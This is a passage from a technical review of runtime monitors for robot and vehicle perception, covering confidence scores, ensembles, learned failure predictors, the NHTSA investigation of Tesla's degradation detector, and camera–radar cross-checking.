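Dario and colleagues' own feature-based monitor probably had this problem. It grouped the features of correct training detections, enclosed each group in a box of allowed values, and raised an alarm when a new detection fell outside every box. On unaltered images it caught 20 percent of the network's errors, the same as the image statistics, but it rejected only 8 percent of the correct answers, compared with 19 percent for the image statistics. Under medium noise it caught 6 percent of the errors and rejected 37 percent of the correct answers. The noise probably made the network miss the runway, which left the monitor with no detection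 to check.

The two kinds of monitor therefore work best together, with the image statistics applied first to remove obviously damaged images. On the unaltered images, the position rules, image statistics and feature boxes combined caught 48 percent of the errors and rejected 39 percent of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so more elaborate ones may do better.

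### Tesla's degradation detector

The largest public case about a monitor of this kind concerns the degradation detector in Tesla's FSD. NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) in October 2024, based on four crashes in reduced visibility. The count had grown to nine when NHTSA closed that stage on March 18, 2026. The conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The one fatal crash took place on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

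NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and extended it from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million vehicles. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The concern now covers the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

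Nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it gave a timely warning. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla says it has dealt with part of the problem at the camera. In an April 2025 earnings call, it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. It is not clear that this helps with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. Tesla's website tells drivers that they must actively supervise the system, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the company wrote that it can drive in a whiteout. Tesla did not immediately respond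 to a request for comment from Bloomberg News when the investigation moved to its second stage.

In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for measurements that would help to settle whether the alleged defect is real. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to state the time

- from the moment when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it,
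- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage,
- from recognition until the alert to the driver, and
- from the alert until disengagement.

The first of these intervals is close to the detection delay, but it starts when the fog bank comes into view, which may be before the fog hides anything. At 25 m/s, a vehicle whose system takes four seconds to recognise the fog travels 100 m before the system can alert anyone. NHTSA also wants to know which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use those distances to work out how much time the detector has at each speed.

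Other questions deal with calibration. NHTSA names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test each one. It asks for their thresholds, their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. The letter also mentions a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

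Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 answers, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and the changes made to reduce needless braking. The answer about the intervals was still due on August 12.

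## Why a model's own confidence misses confident errors

Most perception networks output a confidence score with every answer, so the simplest monitor flags answers with low scores. This catches many ordinary mistakes, but a network can also give a wrong answer a high score, for several unrelated reasons.

### What a softmax score measures

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive scores that add up to 1:

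p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a network classifies image patches into three classes, and one patch gets the logits 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for car. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives scores of 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 percent. A patch showing a mattress gets the logits −4, −6 and −7. These indicate much less support for every class, but the scores are the same, because lowering all the logits by 8 divides all the exponentials by the same factor. The score of 84.4 percent depends only on how far the pedestrian logit is above the other two. The mattress belongs to none of the three classes, but the scores still have to add up to 100 percent. Many detectors have an extra background class, which helps only if the training images contained similar background.

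The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Guérin and colleagues describe it as the logarithm of the logits' summed exponentials (some researchers reverse the sign). The score is 4.2 for the first patch and −3.8 for the mattress. But ordinary training does not control this level, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax scores. A network could add 8 to every logit of an image without changing the loss.

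*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compares energy with a softmax-based score on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Energy was no better at separating these photographs from unfamiliar images. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one (50 percent is chance). With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the softmax-based score reached 94.4 percent and energy 94.6 percent. With everyday photographs of other classes, the results were 89.4 and 88.9 percent.

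### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

A figure at dusk that is only a few pixels tall may be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and no amount of training would settle which. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A person in a wheelchair in full daylight is easy to see, but a network trained on images without wheelchairs has no basis for a correct classification. This is epistemic uncertainty, and developers can reduce it by adding suitable training images.

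Softmax scores reflect the first kind fairly well, because ambiguous training images carry varying labels and the network learns to spread its scores over them. For unfamiliar inputs, training does little to determine the scores. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this with networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The scores were spread out for the ambiguous digits. For pictures of clothing, they could be spread out or concentrated on one digit, and two networks trained on the same data could give opposite results for the same picture.

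A car that slows down will probably identify the figure at dusk as it gets closer, but the network may be just as wrong about the wheelchair at 10 m as at 50 m.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a very common type of network, confidence eventually rises as an input becomes less like the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

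Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The path crosses each region at most once, because the regions are convex, so it must end up in one region and stay there. From then on, each logit follows a straight line:

z_k = α·s_k + a_k

As α grows, the lead of the class with the largest slope s_k grows without limit, so its softmax score approaches 1 even if no training image is nearby. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in that region, which is almost always true. With two classes, slopes of 0.5 and 0.3, and equal constants, the score is 88 percent at α = 10 and 99.995 percent at α = 50.

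The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because their pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested real networks. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9 percent confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the values to the valid range, the network was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of the images. On photographs of house numbers, a more realistic test than noise, the network's average confidence was 80 percent, compared with 95 percent on test photographs of the classes it was trained on.

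They also tried to fix the problem by training the network to give all classes equal scores on noise images. Average confidence fell from 80 to 26 percent on house numbers but stayed at 76 percent on everyday photographs of other classes. These photographs are much closer than noise to what a robot would encounter, so the fix works least well on the kind of input for which a robot most needs it.

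### When different inputs get the same features

The horse whose features end up close to those of cars is an example of feature collapse. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) traces part of this collapse to downsampling, in which a network shrinks the image and so merges fine patterns. Once two inputs have the same features, anything calculated from those features is the same for both, whether it is a softmax score, an energy score or a distance to the training data. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a small example in which test accuracy cannot reveal the collapse.

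The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g to its input, so that f(x) = x + g(x). If g never changes by more than c times the change in x, and c is below 1, then

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≥ (1 − c)·‖x₁ − x₂‖

With c = 0.9, two inputs that are 10 units apart stay at least 1 unit apart after the block. Developers limit c by scaling down the weights, a method called spectral normalisation. They usually let c exceed 1 because it works better, but then the minimum separation is no longer guaranteed.

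Mukhoti and colleagues used this method and then measured the density of training data around each new input's features. The AUROC rose from 94.4 to 97.9 percent for house numbers and from 89.4 to 91.3 percent for everyday photographs of other classes. The smaller gain on everyday photographs is not surprising, because preserving distances between images does not help a network learn which differences matter, and a patch of sunlight can change more pixels than a child does.

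### Calibrated on average, wrong in the dark

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 percent of the boxes with 90 percent confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Engineers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ w_b·|confidence_b − precision_b|

where w_b is the share of boxes in bin b, and precision is the share of those boxes that are correct.

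Calibration is measured over a whole test set. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes with 90 percent confidence, 800 by day and 200 at night. If 780 of the daytime boxes and 120 of the night-time boxes are correct, 900 are correct overall, which matches the stated confidence perfectly. But only 60 percent of the night-time boxes are correct, so the stated confidence is far too high for a car that drives only at night.

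Temperature scaling is the standard fix. Developers divide all the logits by a number T, which they choose using images kept out of training. With T = 2, the pedestrian's score in the first example falls from 84.4 to 62.9 percent. The order of the classes stays the same, so no wrong answer becomes right. Temperature scaling also cannot fix the ReLU problem, because a lead that grows without limit still grows without limit after division by 2.

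In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested how well temperature scaling works when conditions change. They fitted a temperature for each class of a camera-based 3D object detector on ordinary street scenes. They then tested the detector on other ordinary scenes and on scenes with simulated sensor and weather problems, averaging the latter results over the types of problem and three levels of severity. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 8.6 to 5.3 percent on ordinary scenes and from 13.0 to 10.3 percent on corrupted ones. The scaled detector was therefore less well calibrated in bad conditions than the unscaled detector was in good ones. Their own method, which also adjusts the temperature when an object's features are unlike those of correct training detections, reduced the error on corrupted scenes further, to 9.7 percent.

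### Asking several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, usually about five, that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by switching off a random selection of its units on each of several runs. Both methods treat disagreement as a sign of ignorance:

disagreement = H(average of the scores) − average of H(scores)

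H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction between two classes and 0 for a prediction made with certainty. If two networks both answer 50/50, the disagreement is 0 and the image is probably ambiguous. If one is 99 percent sure of a pedestrian and the other 99 percent sure of a cyclist, their average prediction is still 50/50, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović et al., 2026) compared the methods on street scenes from Cityscapes, first in clear air and then with simulated fog that cut visibility to 150 m. Accuracy here is mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The times cover only the last part of the network because all the methods shared the part that processes the image.

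| Method | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.8% | 17.1% | 37.8 | 26.1 | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout, five runs at once | 10.9% | 14.6% | 38.5 | 26.4 | 18.4 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 9.8% | 12.1% | 38.8 | 26.4 | 53.4 ms |

The ensemble's confidence in fog was almost as reliable as the single network's in clear air, but the ensemble was hardly more accurate in fog than the single network. The benefit also depends on the detector. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that neither an ensemble of six nor dropout improved calibration on ordinary scenes, partly because merging the sets of boxes combined small objects that were close together.

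Ensembles are limited mainly by mistakes their members share. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, a single network got 4.0 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. If five such networks made their errors independently, a majority vote would get about 0.06 percent wrong. Their ensemble of five, which averaged the scores, got 3.4 percent wrong. Different starting weights cannot make up for a gap in the training data, so five networks trained without wheelchairs may well agree on the same wrong answer. In Yang and colleagues' ensemble, the members also shared the image-processing part, so any feature collapse there would affect all five.

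Evidential networks are designed to estimate ignorance in a single run. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes instead of scores. The probability of a class is (e_k + 1)/S and the ignorance is K/S, where S is the total evidence plus K. With three classes and evidence of 7, 1 and 1, the first class gets 67 percent and the ignorance is 25 percent. With no evidence, each class gets 33 percent and the ignorance is 100 percent. Softmax scores always sum to 1, but the total evidence for a mattress can be low. However, the network must still learn to output little evidence for a mattress, usually from training data without any mattresses, and it computes the evidence from features that may have collapsed.

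### The missing box

All of these scores describe answers the network has given, but an object detector's most dangerous mistake is often to miss an object entirely. If it finds three cars with 95 percent confidence each and overlooks a child, every score in its output is high. The calibration error does not reflect the missed child either, because it is computed only from the boxes the detector produced.

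The detector may still have generated a box for the child and then discarded it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains that detectors generate many candidate boxes and discard most of them because their confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, a box on the child with a score of 20 percent is discarded. A monitor could read the discarded boxes, but there are many of them (the detectors of Beemelmanns and colleagues generate 900 candidates per frame), and most are rightly discarded. A low score is also ambiguous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that, in the YOLO family of detectors, a score of 50 percent can mean either an even chance that an object is there or a certain object with a badly placed box.

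Ensembles help if at least one member finds the object. Yang and colleagues score each object by multiplying the highest confidence any member gives it by the share of members that detect it. If two of five members detect an object and the higher of their confidences is 80 percent, the object scores 32 percent. If all five miss a child in the road, there is no disagreement between them to reveal the error.

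A planner needs the probability that a given area is empty. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) drew random rectangles on Cityscapes images to test whether ordinary detectors can supply this probability. For two well-known detectors, the calibration error was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that error probably comes from combining the scores of small image patches as if they were independent. If 100 patches each have a 95 percent chance of being empty, multiplying those chances gives only a 0.6 percent chance that the whole area is empty.

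Riedlinger and colleagues instead trained a network to predict a density λ of object centres across the image. The probability that an area A contains no centre is then

P(A is empty) = exp(−∫_A λ)

so an area with 0.1 expected objects is empty with a probability of 90 percent. A version that also accounts for the objects' size had a calibration error of 0.07 to 0.11 on rectangles of the same size. It was less accurate as a detector, with a mean average precision of 49 to 55, compared with 57 and 59 for the two ordinary ones. The estimate also covers only noise in the data, so a network trained without wheelchairs could still predict a density near zero where one is standing.

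Checking whether the image looks unfamiliar does not solve the problem either. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) applied three out-of-distribution scores to a detector's features to find photographs where it had missed a person. The AUROC was between 52.5 and 54.3 percent, barely better than chance, and they trained a separate model to predict the misses instead.

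### Why engineers use these scores anyway

A softmax score takes no extra computation, because the network has already produced it. It also ranks ordinary errors well, because many of these occur where two classes look alike and their logits are close together, and softmax measures that closeness.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the plain softmax score with more elaborate scores, including several based on dropout with 50 runs per image. The test images included tissue samples, wildlife photographs, artificially corrupted pictures and objects from unknown classes. For each score, they rejected the least trusted answers and measured the error rate among the rest, averaged over all possible thresholds. The softmax score did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found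 no advanced score that beat it consistently across datasets. The best available score can still let dangerous errors through, and neither study tested missed objects, because both used classifiers that label a whole image.

Low confidence is a good reason for a robot to slow down or take another look, and conformal prediction can set the threshold for this with a statistical guarantee. High confidence is much weaker evidence that perception is working. A car can reasonably brake for a pedestrian detection with a score of 30 percent, but it should not treat a lane with no detections as clear until something other than the detector, such as lidar, confirms it.

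## Training a second model to predict failure

Developers can also train a separate model to predict when the perception model will be wrong. Researchers call this introspective perception, and it takes four steps:

1. Run the perception system on recorded sensor data.
2. Compare each output with a more reliable reference and attach a failure label, which records whether the output was wrong or by how much.
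3. Train a second model to predict this label from the raw image, from the perception network's internal features, or from both.
4. Run the second model on the robot. When the predicted error is high, the robot slows down, looks again or ignores the suspicious part of the image.

Developers need the reference only for training, so the robot can do without the correct answer while it is running. With f(x) and Ω(x) again standing for the model's answer and the correct one, the label is

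z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ Ω(x), and 0 otherwise

and the second model learns to estimate Pr(z = 1 | x). For a measurement such as distance, developers allow a tolerance or predict the size of the error.

They could train the second model on crashes instead, but a well-developed robot rarely crashes. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) therefore splits the prediction in two:

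Pr(failure | image) = ∫ Pr(failure | φ) · Pr(φ | image) dφ

Here φ stands for features that a model learns by predicting perception errors. These errors are common, so the model has many examples from which to learn φ, and only the link between φ and a failed trip has to be learned from the few recorded failures.

### A drone in a forest

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version built for a small drone that flew between trees using one forward-facing camera. Software on the ground estimated depth from the images, checked 78 possible 5 m paths for collisions, and chose the best.

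For the training data, they added a stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing the views from two lenses, and treated its depth map as correct. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly classified as safe or colliding. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and used 50,000 for training. They kept continuous stretches of video together when splitting the data so that nearly identical frames would not end up in both parts.

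The second model combined a network that processed single images with one that processed the apparent motion between frames. When its score, which ranged from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and moved up, down or sideways without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the score fell. Daftry and colleagues chose these movements because fast turns and bad exposure were known to disrupt the depth estimate, so the movements also gave the drone a better view.

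With the second model, the drone flew more than 1,000 m on average at 1.5 m/s before a pilot had to prevent a crash. It flew farther than without the model, especially where the trees were dense. This result shows the combined effect of the model and the manoeuvres it triggered. Measuring the model's own contribution would also require triggering the same manoeuvres at random times, and Daftry and colleagues do not report that comparison.

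They did test the predictions separately, by discarding the most suspicious images and measuring the depth error on the rest. The second model was better at picking out the images to discard than the depth estimator's own uncertainty. When the depth estimator was poor, its uncertainty was close to useless, but the second model still helped.

### Robots that label their own mistakes

*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicts errors for small patches of the image. A robot could not work out which way to steer from a single score for the whole image. Its wheeled robot used two cameras to mark points on the ground ahead as free or blocked, and a Kinect depth sensor provided the reference. Each patch got one of four labels: correctly detected obstacle, correctly detected free ground, false obstacle or missed obstacle. A planner can use the distinction between the two errors, because a false obstacle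 causes a detour while a missed one can cause a collision.

A 1.4 km drive produced about 6 million labelled patches without human annotation. Only one robot in a fleet has to carry the depth sensor, because the others can use copies of the trained model. In one scene, two obstacle detectors both mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, but only one overlooked a bare wall. The second model, trained separately for each detector, correctly predicted each detector's pattern of errors.

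*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) extended the method to a robot that estimates its position by tracking visual features, such as the corners of a window, from frame to frame. The labels came mainly from later observations. After the robot had moved on and improved its map, the software calculated where each feature should have appeared in the earlier image and measured the error as the distance from there to where the tracker had put it. Rabiee and Biswas kept only data for which the estimated motion agreed with lidar measurements.

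The second model learned to predict large errors on reflections, pedestrians and the robot's own moving shadow, although nobody had listed these as problems. The software gave features in such places less weight instead of raising an alarm. In tests on campus routes, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 m. The method made almost no difference on KITTI, an easier set of road recordings. On two simulated routes, it lost track more often than the original software because it discarded unreliable features during fast turns and found too few new ones to replace them.

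### Predicting that a detector has missed someone

Zimmermann and colleagues developed Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), which learns from failure labels to find photographs in which a detector missed a person. A photograph counts as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it, meaning that no box with at least 50 percent confidence overlapped the person well enough.

KGFP reads the detector's internal features and a second description of the photograph from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two encoders turn these into lists of 64 numbers, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

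s = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Training raises s when the detector has found everyone and lowers it when the detector has missed someone. KGFP rejects the photograph if s is below a threshold. In 64 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, which gives an s near 0. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore expect an input that neither encoder can represent meaningfully to trigger an alarm by default.

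KGFP's threshold was set to reject 5 percent of the ordinary photographs in which the detector had missed nobody. For the photographs each method accepted, the table gives the share of people the detector found. The unfamiliar sets include drawings, paintings and tattoos as well as bad weather.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
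| Accept everything | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| DINO features with failure labels | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, KGFP reduced the share of missed people from 35.7 to 15.5 percent. The angle contributed little, since an ordinary classifier using the same two sets of features reached 83.7 percent. Most of the gain seems to come from combining failure labels with the detector's own features.

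Some of it may also come from rejecting crowded scenes. The test photographs contain four people on average, and a single miss makes a photograph unsafe, so a model that rejected photographs just for being crowded would do fairly well. The 5 percent also counts only needless rejections. A car with this detector would slow down much more often, because it would also slow down for the photographs that KGFP rejects correctly. KGFP has to run DINO alongside the detector, which adds delay. Zimmermann and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

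### What the labels leave out

A second model can learn only the failures recorded in its labels, and every source of labels misses some. Human annotators, like those who marked the people in Zimmermann and colleagues' photographs, can mark only what they can see. If a pedestrian is invisible in the dark, they draw no box, and a detector that misses the pedestrian is scored as correct. Annotation is also expensive, so it covers few of the places where a robot will work.

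A better sensor removes that drawback but has its own blind spots. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor labels only when there was little sun. Their second model therefore had no examples from bright sunlight, when glare is likely worst. If the cameras and the reference sensor both miss a glass door, the label marks the door as free space.

Every robot can use later observations to check its earlier perception, but this reveals only errors that the robot eventually corrects. A car that detects a cyclist at 20 m can use that detection to identify its earlier failure to detect the same cyclist at 50 m. If it never detects the cyclist, it has no later detection to reveal the error.

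Failed missions show which errors matter, but they are rare and reveal little about when or why things went wrong. Using the monitor also makes them rarer. Once a robot stops at every alarm, its developers no longer find out which of those situations would have ended in failure.

A perception model usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training images than on new ones, so labels from those images can make it look more reliable than it is. Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP on photographs from the detector's own training set. Their results on new photographs suggest this did not do much harm, but separate data would be safer. The labels also go out of date when developers retrain the perception model. Rabiee and Biswas expect a small update to require only some further training of the second model.

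### Robot policies without a perception output

Many newer robot arms run a policy that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the cloth" directly into movements. The policy doesn't produce a list of objects that developers could mark as right or wrong, so they usually label each whole run as a success or a failure.

Monitors for these policies use several kinds of evidence. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, feeds the policy's internal features to a small network trained on successful and failed runs. Sentinel, by Agia and colleagues, includes a check called STAC that samples several actions from the policy and measures how inconsistent they are. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines the spread of the sampled actions with a check for unfamiliar images. Like agreement within an ensemble, consistency is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that mistakes a shadow for a cup may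 propose the same bad grasp every time. Inconsistent actions can also be harmless, for example when the arm could reach around an object on either side.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, added a prediction of what the next movement will lead to. ReAP first trains a detector to score the risk in the current images. Every step of a successful run gets the label 0, and step t of a failed run with T steps gets

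y_t = t/(T − 1)

so the label rises steadily from 0 to 1. This spares the developers from marking when each failure began, but the labels are crude. In a failed run of 101 steps, step 50 gets 0.5 even if the arm dropped the cup at step 20.

A second network then takes the detector's summary of the current images and the policy's proposed movements, and predicts what the summary will be after those movements. The detector scores this predicted summary too, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high, so the robot could stop before it makes a bad movement. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor movements from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4 to 66.5 percent, so it does use the proposed movements. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, and 50 percent is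 chance.

They also compared the methods on three real-robot tasks, using 40 recorded runs per task. The times include the 67 ms that the policy itself takes.

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61.3% | 72.1% | 54.6% | 224 ms |
| FIPER | 51.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% | 225 ms |
| SAFE | 68.8% | 89.2% | 68.1% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 81 ms |

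With 40 runs per task, the small gaps between ReAP and SAFE on the cloth and plate tasks are weak evidence that either method is better. On a measure that also rewards early alarms, SAFE did slightly better than ReAP at folding cloth. Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and changed SAFE's training labels to match their own.

A more accurate failure predictor can raise its alarms later. On one simulated benchmark, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 80.8 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for ReAP, but its alarms came on average 81 percent of the way through a failed run, compared with 33 percent for ReAP. These averages count a missed failure as 100 percent.

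#### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can judge whether a task is going well. It can use general knowledge, such as what a folded cloth looks like, but it is usually slower than a small monitor. Sentinel uses one to check progress alongside its test of the actions. Liu and colleagues tested RoboMeter, a vision-language model that estimates how much of a task is complete. It was about as accurate as ReAP's detector but took 109 ms per check, compared with 10 ms. It also gave some failed runs high progress scores.

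In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision-language model for continuous monitoring. They trained it first on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, then on up to 100 labelled runs of four tasks. RoboMonitor uses the instruction and the last eight sets of camera images to estimate which phase the task is in, whether it has failed and whether it is complete. Each estimate takes 180 to 200 ms. This delay is acceptable for an arm that can pick up a dropped part again, but a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m in 200 ms.

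In 40 trials, a real two-armed robot packed reels into a box while RoboMonitor monitored it for failures. RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them by running a predefined recovery routine. The robot completed 35 of the trials and never started an unnecessary recovery. Because the sample is small, detecting 15 of 18 failures is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 59 to 96 percent. Even if one trial in 40 led to an unnecessary recovery on average, 40 trials would show none more than a third of the time.

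The main limit on performance was the number of failure labels. Ajith and colleagues measured failure detection by average precision, which is high when the moments the detector scores as most suspicious are real failures. Average precision rose from 46 percent with 52 labelled runs to 72 percent with 100. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model given only a few examples and no extra training, reached 33 percent.

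All of these monitors detect task failure, and perception failure is only one of its causes. An arm may drop a reel because it misjudged the reel's position, because the gripper slipped or because someone bumped the table. The right response depends on the cause. After a slip, a second attempt may well succeed, but an arm that sees the reel in the wrong place will probably miss it again. The monitors can also fail to detect a perception failure that does no harm during the run.

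*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature. It distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical support and purely empirical results. The 15 detections out of 18 are a purely empirical result.

### When the second model is wrong too

The main objection to introspective perception is that the second model is also a trained network, so an unfamiliar input may mislead both models. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the second model has an easier task. Estimating distances in a very dark image may be impossible, but recognising that the image is too dark is simple. This is a good answer when the image lacks information, but it does not help with the person in a wheelchair in full daylight, where the image is clear and the gap is in both models' training data.

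An experiment in a simulator tested the objection with a learned depth estimator. The estimator and the second model were trained in a simulated city and tested in an unfamiliar residential area. The second model's recall fell from 87.0 to 81.6 percent. Recall here appears to be the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of correct estimates left unflagged, since a method that flagged almost nothing scored 50 percent. The recall of an ensemble of three depth estimators fell less, from 85.3 to 82.7 percent, but the ensemble took 245 ms per image, compared with 17 ms for the second model. The second model was therefore still of some use in a new place, but both places came from the same simulator, and a real robot may face bigger changes.

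Another approach is to measure the second model's own uncertainty. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas did this with Monte Carlo dropout, running the second model 20 times per patch. When they discarded the 30 percent of patches on which the runs disagreed most, the model's accuracy rose from about 90 to more than 96 percent. But the test terrain resembled the training terrain. In the simulated residential area, an ensemble of three such models was hardly better than a single one.

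KGFP relies on DINO's broader training and on the expectation that strange inputs will cause alarms by default. The unfamiliar sets in the table test this directly. KGFP should have rejected most of the drawings and tattoos on which the detector failed, but in the unfamiliar images that KGFP accepted, the detector found only 34.2 percent of the people. KGFP's AUROC fell from 92.9 percent on ordinary photographs to 80.3 percent on the unfamiliar sets. The nearest-neighbor distance scored lower on those sets, at 68.9 percent, but did better than KGFP on sketches at the chosen threshold. A designer therefore has reason to run both, since a check for unfamiliar images can catch some inputs on which the second model's prediction is unreliable.

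Robots can also keep collecting labels where they work, so fewer inputs remain unfamiliar. Rabiee and Biswas consider this a main advantage of automatic labels. The new labels help only after the robot has encountered a new situation at least once, which is acceptable for a delivery robot that bumps into a reflective wall but not for a car encountering a wheelchair user for the first time.

More training cannot add information that the camera never recorded. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, a second model that reads the same image can at best recognise the fog, while radar may still detect the person.

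## Comparing camera, lidar and radar with one another

Comparing camera data with data from a sensor that works on a different physical principle can reveal objects that are missing from the image, and it requires no examples of past failures. The comparison is difficult because camera, lidar and radar measure different quantities, at different moments and from different places on the robot.

### What each sensor measures

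A camera records the brightness and colour of light. This makes it the best of the three for telling a cyclist from a signpost, but software has to infer distances from the image. A lidar measures distance directly, usually from the time a laser pulse takes to return, and produces a cloud of 3D points. A car's radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects them, but its points are much sparser than a lidar's.

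The table shows how well each sensor copes with common conditions. It draws mainly on the review by Possenti and colleagues.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Poor | Good | Good |
| Low sun or headlights | Poor | Usually good | Good |
| Fog or heavy rain | Poor | Poor | Usually good |
| Reflecting structures at the roadside | Good | Usually good | Ghost targets |
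| Water or dirt on the sensor | Poor | Poor | Weaker signal |

A camera pairs better with radar than with lidar in fog, but dirty spray from a truck can affect all three sensors.

### A comparison step by step

Suppose a camera detects a van 42 m ahead, and a monitor checks this detection against the radar.

1. Align the clocks. The radar takes its measurement 0.04 seconds after the camera. The car is closing on the van at 10 m/s, so the software moves the camera's detection 0.4 m closer.
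2. Align the coordinates. The radar sits in the bumper, 1.6 m ahead of the camera. In general, the software converts a position p into p′ = Rp + t, where the rotation R and the shift t come from calibration.
3. Predict the radar measurement, which should be 42 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 40 m. The software also checks that the van is within the radar's field of view and that nothing hides it. Otherwise a missing radar detection means nothing.
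4. Match the objects. The software pairs the two sensors' detections so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. An object without a nearby partner is either a ghost or something the other sensor missed.
5. Compute the residual. If the radar measures 37 m, the residual is −3 m. The software divides it by the expected spread, √(σ_camera² + σ_radar²). With standard deviations of 2 m and 0.2 m, the spread is 2.01 m, so the residual is only 1.5 times the usual error. A radar distance of 30 m would give a ratio of 5.
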